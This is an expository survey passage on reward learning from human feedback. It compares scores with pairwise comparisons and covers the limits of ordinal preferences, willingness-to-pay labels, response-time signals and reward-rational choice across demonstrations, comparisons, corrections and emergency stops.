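Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a designer can collect at most $n$ answers about $d$ items. A score equals the item's true value plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, in which the perceived difference between two items has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$.

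If the designer spreads the scores evenly, each item gets $n/d$ of them, and the average squared error in its estimated value is

$$E_{\text{scores}} = \sigma_s^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

With 10 clips, 200 scores and $\sigma_s = 2$, each clip gets 20 scores and the squared error is 4/20, or 0.2. For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues proved that the best method's error in the worst case lies between two limits, provided $n$ is large enough:

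$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

$\kappa$ is the chance that the better of two items wins multiplied by the chance that it loses, when the items are as far apart as the model allows. The further apart the items can be, the smaller $\kappa$ is.

Because $d/n$ appears in every expression, collecting more answers reduces the error from comparisons and from scores at the same rate. The choice between them therefore depends on the noise and on how spread out the items are, not on the size of the project. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a small sample of each kind of answer on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise before choosing.

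The constants are much less useful. Suppose $\sigma_c$ is 1 and the best and worst items can be two points apart. The better one then wins 97.7% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.022, and $5/\kappa^2$ is about 10,000. Scores must be more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better, and comparisons must be about 240 times as noisy as scores before it guarantees that scores do better. Any realistic case falls in between, where the theorem doesn't establish which is better. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to later work.

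A standard statistical formula gives a better idea of where the boundary lies. Imagine a person who could report the perceived difference as a number, with the same error as in a comparison. For two items $z$ standard deviations apart, the bare answer "A is better" carries this fraction of the information in that number:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, and "information" means how precisely a large number of such answers would determine the size of the difference. The fraction is 64% for two equally good items, 44% for items one standard deviation apart, 13% at two and 1.5% at three. Reducing a judgement to a single bit therefore loses little information when the items are close, but nearly all of it when they are far apart, because almost everyone then gives the same answer.

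For the two clips in the earlier example, $m$ comparisons would estimate the one-point gap with a squared error of about $2.3/m$. The same number of scores, half for each clip, would have a squared error of $16/m$, so one comparison is worth about seven scores. Even if the scores had an error of 1 instead of 2, their squared error would be $4/m$, still worse than for comparisons, because each score concerns only one clip. But if the clips were three points apart, the squared error for comparisons would rise to about $69/m$, and even the noisier scores would be much more accurate. People would still pick the better clip almost every time, so their answers would give very little information about how much better it was.

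The accuracy of comparisons also depends on which pairs people judge. If people compare only neighbours in a long line of items, each estimate depends on a chain of other estimates, and the errors build up. In the worst case, the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. It grows only with the square if comparisons cover all pairs evenly, or if people compare every item with one fixed item. Experiments on Mechanical Turk with 140 workers per task were generally consistent with this. The line gave the worst results and the even spread gave the best. Scores do not have this problem, because a score for one item does not depend on which other items people have judged.

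Shah and colleagues also tested how accurately the items' true values can be estimated from pooled answers. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers who had compared items and five who had scored them, and estimated the values from each group's answers. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks, even though each comparing worker had apparently given half as many answers. They also gave more accurate values for city distances and piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been almost equally noisy, scores gave slightly more accurate values, with a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358.

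The result for city distances looks doubtful. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.547 from comparisons and only 0.085 from scores. An error rate of 20% should give a tau of about 0.6, whereas 0.085 is close to what the old error rate of 46% would give. The 2015 paper revised the error rate but kept the pooled figures from 2014, so the large advantage of comparisons on this task may come from the old data.

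### Fifteen experts and 150 Chinese paintings

In all of these experiments, different people did the scoring and the comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people do both. They recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, split them into three groups of five, and gave each group 50 paintings of one genre (flower-and-bird, landscape or figure). Each expert scored all 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

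The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which is 0 if a group's rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Paintings have no correct ranking, but the experts had also sorted them by discussion into high, medium and low quality. For sets of three paintings, one from each level, the rankings from comparisons matched this order 92% of the time, and the rankings from scores matched it 86% of the time.

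However, these figures overstate the reliability of comparisons. An expert's ranking by score uses only 50 numbers from 1 to 5, so many paintings tie. The same expert's ranking by comparison uses 612 answers, with each painting appearing about 24 times, so many individual mistakes cancel out.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked at agreement on individual pairs. They used each expert's scores to infer which painting the expert would have preferred in each of the 612 pairs, then compared these inferred preferences with the direct comparisons. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when their preferences were inferred from scores. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. So the advantage of comparisons does not come only from averaging more answers. Some of it may come from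 the coarse scale, since an expert with only five grades has to give the same grade to many paintings that differ slightly.

In a further check with smaller panels, a ranking from a single expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts, versus 0.791 for a ranking from a single expert's scores. This equalises the number of people but not the number of answers, because one expert gave 612 comparisons and only 50 scores.

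The order of the two stages may also have helped comparisons. The experts always scored the paintings first, so they already knew them when they began comparing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an order effect. But they did help the experts with scoring by keeping reference paintings for each grade on screen throughout.

The biggest difference was in effort. Scoring took about seven hours of expert time, and comparing took about 108. Seven hours of comparing would have produced about 40 comparisons per expert. Linking 50 paintings into a single ranking takes at least 49, so no expert could have produced a complete ranking alone in the time that scoring took. In 108 hours, the experts could have scored every painting about 15 times. Repeated scoring would average out an expert's momentary errors, though not lasting differences in taste or severity. The study shows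 that comparisons are more consistent than scores, but not that comparing is a better use of the same amount of expert time.

Scores were better than comparisons for setting the scale, because comparisons set no zero point and the experts never compared paintings from different groups. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to convert thousands of comparisons into values from 1 to 5. When neither method used scores, the two sets of values differed by 0.28 points on average. The average difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers tied the scale to the three to six paintings in each group whose scores the experts agreed on most.

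### Does comparing save time?

Two small studies from the same university department in 2026 timed people giving scores and making comparisons, and got conflicting results. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), participants scored ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them, and compared ten pairs. A comparison took 10.7 seconds on average, and scoring a painting took 27.3. Comparing saved more time for paintings of recognisable scenes than for abstract ones.

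Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions described images. Scoring a captioned image took 10.2 seconds. Choosing the better match from two captioned images took 9.5 seconds, as did choosing the better of two captions for one image. These differences were not significant, and three of the eight people were slower at comparing two captioned images than at scoring one. Minni and colleagues suggest that reading takes most of the time in this task, and a comparison roughly doubles the reading.

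That explanation also fits the figures from Mechanical Turk fairly well. Examining two items takes longer than examining one, but choosing between them may take less thought than settling on a number. Comparing should therefore save time per answer when the items are quick to examine and hard to score, as paintings are, but save little or no time when each item is long. Workers took 79 seconds per answer to compare paragraphs for spelling mistakes and 66 seconds to count the mistakes in one paragraph.

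The two studies also had conflicting results on reliability. People judging paintings agreed less when they compared than when they scored, with a correlation about 30% lower. For captions, comparing led to more agreement: 95% for pairs of captioned images and 90% for two captions of the same image, compared with 85% when the researchers worked out preferences from scores.

Neither result is very informative. Bethi and colleagues removed two of their seven participants for giving the same answer throughout, which left five. When they worked out preferences from the scores, they also left out pairs with equal scores. This favours scoring, because those pairs are probably the hardest to agree on. The caption study left out equal scores too, but its pairs of captioned images were easy to compare. They were 2.6 points apart on average on a five-point scale, so most people could hardly have disagreed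 about them.

### When the same person's answers conflict

*Peering Through Preferences*, by Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover, compared ratings and rankings as feedback for language models. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the two disagreed on a substantial fraction of items even when they came from the same people. If scores and comparisons both measured the same stable opinion, a person's scores would nearly always predict their comparisons.

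Disagreement between scores and comparisons is a problem for anyone who treats the two as interchangeable, since the choice of question can change which answer a model learns to give. Its implications for reliability are less clear. In the example of clips one point apart, scores give the right order 64% of the time and comparisons 84%. If the errors are independent, the two will contradict each other about 40% of the time, even though the person's opinion is stable and both questions measure the same thing. Noisy answers about similar clips can therefore produce frequent conflict. The conflict could also mean that people attend to different qualities when they score and when they compare, in which case neither answer is simply a worse version of the other. The number of conflicts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right or which answer to trust.

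### Why machine translation went back to scores

Machine translation researchers have used both comparisons and scores for longer than researchers in most fields. WMT, the conference that runs the field's main annual evaluation, used to ask people to rank several translations of the same sentence, typically five at a time, but in 2017 it made direct scores from 0 to 100 its main method.

Raters often disagreed about the rankings, even though consistency was supposed to be the strength of comparisons. Rankings also could not show whether one year's systems were better than the previous year's, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. WMT standardised each person's scores to correct for lenient and stern raters, and used hidden test items to detect careless ones.

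Scores from crowd workers did not reliably separate the best translation systems. Later evaluations therefore asked professional translators to mark each error in a translation and say how serious it was. The score was calculated from these marks, so translators did not have to decide what a number such as 70 meant.

This history does not show that people score more reliably than they compare, because ranking five translations is harder than choosing between two, and WMT changed its quality checks along with its question. Researchers have also returned to comparison in a new form. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had annotators judge translations side by side. Zhao and colleagues report that these annotators agreed with one another more than annotators who marked errors in one translation at a time.

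## What is lost when people only say which of two is better?

A comparison leaves out how much better the preferred item is, even if people never make a mistake when comparing. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two language models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, and avoiding it is worth 100 units. On two other prompts, B's answers are slightly better written, which is worth 0.2 units each time. B therefore wins two of the three comparisons, although A's total is 99.6 units higher. Researchers call feedback that gives only an order *ordinal*, and feedback that also gives the size of the differences *cardinal*.

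Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but not how strongly. That is enough if the developer can build a model that gives the better answer to every prompt. Strength matters when getting one thing means giving up another. For example, a model may be too small to improve on every prompt at once. Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Even if we know that arriving is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, we can't work out how much risk of a crash a self-driving car should accept. The same problem arises when one policy has to serve people who want different things.

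Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by training a language model with DPO and tracking its loss on 100 held-out prompts. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it was higher than at the start. Some of these increases may reflect real trade-offs, but poor generalisation to some new prompts would produce the same pattern.

### Two developers who give identical answers

Whitfill and Slocum also turned their example into a proof. In it, two developers are choosing between two models that differ on only two prompts. Both prefer the first model's answer to prompt 1 and the second model's answer to prompt 2. One cares mostly about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model overall, while the other cares mostly about prompt 2 and prefers the second. They agree whenever they compare answers to the same prompt, so an algorithm that learns only from these comparisons receives the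 same data from both and has to choose the same model for both. One of them therefore gets the model they like less, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

The proof concerns a single developer's values, so it does not depend on disagreement between labellers. It shows that no algorithm can always find the best model, but not how often algorithms fail or by how much. It also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Asking the two developers which model they prefer overall is also a comparison, and it would tell them apart immediately, but the question is very hard to answer. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

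### Requests as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) studied how large the loss can be, using a simplified picture of a language model. In this picture, the model has a fixed set of strategies for answering after its initial training, such as replying directly or checking every step. Further training changes only which strategy it uses for which request. The model cannot have a separate rule for every request, so it has to treat many of them alike.

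This makes training resemble an election in which the requests are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each request's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer it. Requests that the model treats alike form an electoral district, and the same strategy wins for all of them.

The table shows a district with three requests, using made-up values that follow the pattern of an example by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi.

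| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Language models are usually trained on comparisons through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which uses a reward model in the same way as the 2017 system. If people compare all pairs equally often, RLHF will choose the strategy that beats the most rivals, as would a voting rule called the Borda count. It selects A, although C has the highest total. C never comes first but always does fairly well. A different voting rule would not solve the problem, because the same ballots can come from different values. If C's values were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, every ballot would stay the same, but A would be the best choice.

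With more strategies, the loss can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of requests that the model cannot tell apart, each with a different favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and the others 0. In the other nine, every strategy is worth almost exactly 0.01, and the favourite is only slightly better than the rest. Using the first group's favourite everywhere gives an average value of about 0.109. But the ballots do not show which group has the strong preference, and an algorithm that picks one of the ten favourites at random gets 0.019 on average, which is 5.7 times worse. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same algorithm would do about 51 times worse.

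Zhao, Dai and Awasthi proved that for any model and any training method, there is some goal for which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The proof assumes that there are far more requests than strategies, and far more than the model can distinguish. It also describes the worst case, and the gap may be much smaller for real goals. If a model could recognise each kind of request and use the best strategy for it, knowing the order of the strategies would again be enough.

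The researchers think careful reasoning is a realistic compromise candidate. A model that *backtracks*, or goes back to check or correct its steps, takes longer but catches some errors. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. They then had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro play the part of a human judge, and it preferred the answer without backtracking for a substantial majority of the questions. Because both answers were always correct, the test left out questions where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer. It shows that backtracking can lose comparisons when it turns out to be unnecessary, but not that these losses outweigh the wins across all questions.

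### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

A common reply draws on Thurstone's idea that inconsistent answers reveal the size of a difference. The two proofs exclude this information by assuming perfectly consistent answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if people prefer one item with probability $p$, the gap in value is

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If someone prefers one option to another 95% of the time, the implied gap in value is 2.94, about 15 times the 0.20 implied by a 55% preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many independent answers from one person about each pair would recover all of that person's values, apart from the zero point. Training could then find the best option.

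Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one answer for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. For example, a thousand single answers about different spelling mistakes show how often people prefer correct spelling.

Learning from similar pairs does not help much when people are nearly unanimous. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound health advice to dangerous advice. Under the formula, the chance of a dissenting answer falls from about one in 22,000 at a gap of 10 to less than one in $10^{43}$ at a gap of 100, so nobody could collect enough answers to tell these gaps apart.

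Answers of intermediate quality can help measure the gap between two answers when almost everyone prefers the same one. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, each gap is 2.2 in log-odds, and the two add up to a gap of 4.4 between A and C. But this total reflects how easily people can tell A from B and B from C, which may have little to do with how much the difference between A and C matters.

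A good fit to the data does not show that rewards measure how much better one answer is than another, either. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times as often it appears among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones. If it appears three times as often, its reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, whether it corrects a comma or the dose of a drug.

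The designer must also know how strength and noise are related. The usual method treats the logarithm of an item's Bradley–Terry strength as its value. If the strength itself is the value, choice frequencies depend only on the ratios between values. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 on an important request then produce the same 75% preference as values of 0.003 and 0.001 on a trivial one. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi proved that with this kind of noise, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root. The loss can be larger here because this proof allows some requests to matter more than others, whereas the square-root result holds even if each request's values add up to 1.

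### When people with different values are pooled

The answers discussed so far could all have come from one person, but language models usually learn from many people. Gölz and colleagues studied what happens when those people's values differ. They measured the loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

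Suppose people's values run from 0 to 1 and their rationality coefficient β is 5. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When people compare A with another answer, the minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time. Across all users, A wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. But A is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08. An algorithm that learns only from these comparisons can do no better than guess, so with many answers to choose from, it will probably pick one worth 40% as much as A.

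The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 12), because the share of times they choose an answer cannot exceed 100%.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

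This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. Lower noise makes the possible loss larger here, because people who choose very reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel. In the earlier experiments, low noise made comparisons attractive.

Some methods come closer to this limit than others. RLHF and DPO fit the same reward to everyone, and when β is large their worst-case distortion is at least about twice the minimum. If training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. One reason is that the reward model fits the pairs people compare most often and may put a rarely compared pair in the wrong order. If staying close to the starting point limits the policy to those two answers, it will choose the worse one.

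*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a reward. Its distortion never exceeds the minimum above. All of these results are worst-case, and they assume that different people's values can meaningfully be averaged, so that a value of 1 counts the same for everyone.

Another option is to give different groups of users different mixes of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the distortion for that group approaches 1, without anyone measuring how strong their preferences are. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28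 for Nash learning. A program generated the comparisons from the ratings, and the researchers measured success with other ratings, so the test relies on scores measuring what people want.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking about strength directly, in money. A labeller sees two answers, picks the better one and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount *willingness to pay*. The reward model $\hat r$ then learns to predict the amount $w$ by minimising

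$$\big(\hat r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - w\big)^2,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the two $y$s are the answers. Whitfill and Slocum proved that with enough labels this finds the best model, provided that the stated amounts equal the true differences in value. They also adapted DPO to learn from the amounts.

Five hired labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements of answers from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They estimated that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing, but the time was not measured. The amounts look sensible in extreme cases. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with an explanation of data structures was worth 6.34, while replacing an adequate explanation of the nuclear family with a slightly better one was worth 0.13.

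A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on which answer won, so the amounts contain a pattern that the choices do not. But only the first model was trained to predict amounts. The pattern may also have little to do with importance, since a labeller who always paid more for longer answers would be easy to predict.

Whitfill and Slocum ran three further tests. In the first, labellers compared and priced answers to three prompts, then said which they preferred overall of two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on the comparisons did so in 83%. The two methods gave different results in only 48 cases, where the prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%. Comparisons were therefore usually enough, but knowing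 how strong the preferences were helped a lot in those 48 cases. The researchers had piloted several versions of this test and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

The second test used an existing reward model in place of people. Training on its exact differences in reward led to a 50% higher average reward than training on comparisons. It did better after 2,000 training steps than training on comparisons did after more than 14,000. These labels contained no human error, so the test shows how useful the strength of a preference would be if people could report it perfectly.

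The third test trained language models on the labellers' real answers:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
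| Wins against GPT-4 on difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged importance and separated substance from style. Training on amounts lowered accuracy on style and raised it somewhat on substance, as intended. But most of the gains are small, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them, and both models did little better than chance on the first measure. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With other settings, the model trained on amounts scored from 34% to 65% on the first measure.

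### Is a dollar worth the same to everyone?

Stated amounts solve one of the calibration problems of ordinary scores. A lenient rater adds something to every score, but an amount describes the difference between two answers, so the addition cancels out. Zero also clearly means that the improvement is not worth paying for.

Labellers also differ in how widely they spread their numbers, even when the numbers are amounts of money. A rich labeller may offer ten dollars where a poor one offers one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. Like centring, this works only if labellers see similar mixtures of prompts. If one mostly sees medical errors and another mostly sees spelling mistakes, dividing removes the difference between the two kinds of error that the amounts were meant to show.

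Labellers did not actually pay the amounts they gave, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. It is also unclear whose benefit the amount should reflect, since a labeller pricing medical advice is not the patient who will follow it. For some labels, labellers did not use money but set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and judged other improvements relative to it. The final dataset mixes both kinds of label. Each training example came from a single labeller, so individual errors were not reduced by averaging. On a small separate set, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

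A larger experiment gives some support to stated payments. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to ten dollars. On average, the payments put the four models in the same order as the ratings. For individual participants and topics, payments and ratings agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Stated payments therefore carry information about order. Using them to trade one improvement against another also requires a four-dollar improvement to be worth twice as much as a two-dollar one, which the experiment did not test.

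People may not need to put a number on every comparison. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi point to a result from voting theory: if each voter ranks all the candidates and also gives accurate scores to a few of them, the distortion can stay below a fixed limit however many candidates there are. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Similarly, a few of the painting experts' scores set the scale for thousands of comparisons. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also suggest that people could flag especially bad answers. In the example of models A and B, a single flag on the medical error would be enough to choose the right model.

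### Inferring strength from response times

People may also reveal how strongly they feel without being asked. Psychologists often describe a choice with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold $b$. If the strength of the preference is $v$, then

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

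The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. The second shows why response times could help distinguish strengths even when choices are almost unanimous. With $b = 1$, a person picks the better option more than 99.99% of the time whether the strength is 5 or 10, but the average response time is 0.2 at strength 5 and 0.1 at strength 10.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a group of anonymous people, even if each person answers only once. The method weights each choice by how long it took, and the weighted average approaches the group's true average preference strength as more people answer. In theory, this reduces the distortion caused by pooling to 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that choices alone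 are not enough in general for a model to adapt to unfamiliar people from a few examples, but choices with response times can be.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 98 people's choices between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. They measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the group's average on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Their method scored about 0.998, but choices alone already scored 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement. The theory also assumes everyone has the same threshold. If some people are hastier than others, the method will treat their quick choices as signs of strong preferences.

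Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this assumption by comparing response times only within similar groups of answers, such as those from one person. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups, for example by labeller.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest, on the assumption that faster answers reflect stronger preferences.
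3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

If $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ are the predicted gaps in reward, listed from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, since $e^0 = 1$. Suppose one person answers three questions in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. If the reward model predicts gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5, the ranking has an 18% probability. If it predicts 0.5, 1 and 2 instead, the probability is 3%, so training raises the first gap and lowers the last. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

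The method can use any sign of preference strength, not only response time. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language-model answers in which four people judged every pair. Response times did not help. The labellers also had to explain their choices and judge each answer on several qualities, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. Time spent reading long answers could obscure this elsewhere too.

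Labels marking each preference as slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the amount of agreement among the four people raised it by 3.0 points. With this signal, the reward model matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using about 30% fewer pairs. But this method needs several judgements per pair, and most datasets have only one, so using 30% fewer pairs does not mean 30% less work than usual.

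The test also measured only how often the reward model picked the better answer, not whether it estimated the size of the difference correctly. Agreement between people is a doubtful measure of how much a difference matters. All four people may notice a spelling mistake but split evenly over a medical error that only a doctor would recognise.

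## How much does each kind of feedback tell the learner, and how are they combined?

A learner can infer from one comparison that one clip is at least as good as another. It can infer from one demonstration by a competent person that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory the robot could have produced. Demonstrations should therefore provide much more information, and a learner that can get both should probably ask for a demonstration first. Whether this is true in practice depends on how many answers people can give, how reliable those answers are, and which trade-offs the robot's surroundings contain.

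### Every answer as a choice

In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a single formula for many kinds of feedback, which they called *reward-rational choice*. They treated each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumed that people tend to choose options with a higher reward. As Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, write it, the probability that a person chooses option $c$ from the set $C$ is

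$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $\psi$ translates each option into a piece of behaviour, $R$ is the total reward of that behaviour, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. If the options are two clips and $\beta$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Other kinds of feedback use the same formula with a different set of options:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
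|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the robot could perform | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | That clip |
| Correction | Every push a person could give the robot's arm | The robot's movement, bent by the push |
| Emergency stop | Press the button or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simplifies two of these rows. It treats a demonstration as a series of choices among the actions available at each step, and a correction as a comparison between what the robot did and the improved version.

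The formula applies even to pressing an emergency stop button, which doesn't look like a choice. Suppose a robot with a tray is heading for a vase. If carrying on is worth −4 and standing still is worth 0, a person with $\beta = 1$ presses the button 98% of the time. If carrying on is worth 1, they press it 27% of the time. Leaving the button alone is therefore weak evidence that the robot is doing well. TAMER, by contrast, learned nothing from a trainer's silence.

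Brown and colleagues, following Jeon, Milli and Dragan, also treat praise and blame as choices: a trainer who praises the robot is choosing the behaviour they have just seen, and one who scolds it is choosing the behaviour they expected. This agrees with the experiment in which people praised a virtual dog's detour only if they had previously seen the dog do worse.

Scores don't fit the formula well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as a choice among numbers for the same clip. But every number then stands for the same behaviour and has the same reward, so on a scale from 1 to 10 the formula would give each number a probability of 10%, however good or bad the clip was. The learner needs a further assumption about how people turn rewards into numbers. Metz and colleagues require the clip's total reward to equal its score, but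 a lenient rater and a stern one can give the same clip different scores, and its reward cannot equal both.

The number of options limits how much information one answer can convey. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. A ten-step demonstration with five possible actions at each step picks out one of about 9.8 million sequences, which could convey up to 23 bits. Many of those bits may be unrelated to the reward, though, because a demonstrator often has to pick arbitrarily between equally good actions.

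### Narrowing down the possible rewards

Larian and colleagues asked how many reward functions remain possible after a certain amount of feedback. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$, and that the person never makes a mistake. Each answer then becomes an inequality,

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\text{chosen}) - \Phi(\text{rejected})\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ adds up each feature over a trajectory.

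With only two features, we can picture the whole problem. Suppose Fido's owner dislikes every minute that Fido spends on the path and dislikes every minute in the garden three times as much. There are three ways home:

| Route | Minutes on the path | Minutes in the garden | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along the path | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Short cut | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| Dawdling along the path | 9 | 0 | −9 |

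The learner knows the routes but not the two weights. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which route is best, so we can treat each possible reward function as a direction on a compass. At the start, all 360 degrees are possible. Each inequality rules out every direction on one side of a straight line through the compass's centre.

If the owner compares the direct walk with dawdling and prefers the direct walk, the learner can conclude that time on the path counts against a route, and 180 degrees remain. If the owner demonstrates the direct walk, the learner can conclude that it beats both other routes. Time on the path therefore counts against a route, and a minute in the garden counts against it at least twice as much as a minute on the path, so only 27 degrees remain.

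Demonstrating the walk again leaves the same 27 degrees, because the owner would take the path home whether a minute in the garden were twice as bad as a minute on the path or a hundred times as bad. Comparing the short cut with dawdling reduces this to 11 degrees, even though the owner would never demonstrate either. The owner prefers the short cut, so a minute in the garden can be at most 3.5 times as bad as a minute on the path.

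Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with two types of cell. They repeatedly drew five answers of each kind at random. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited answers, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

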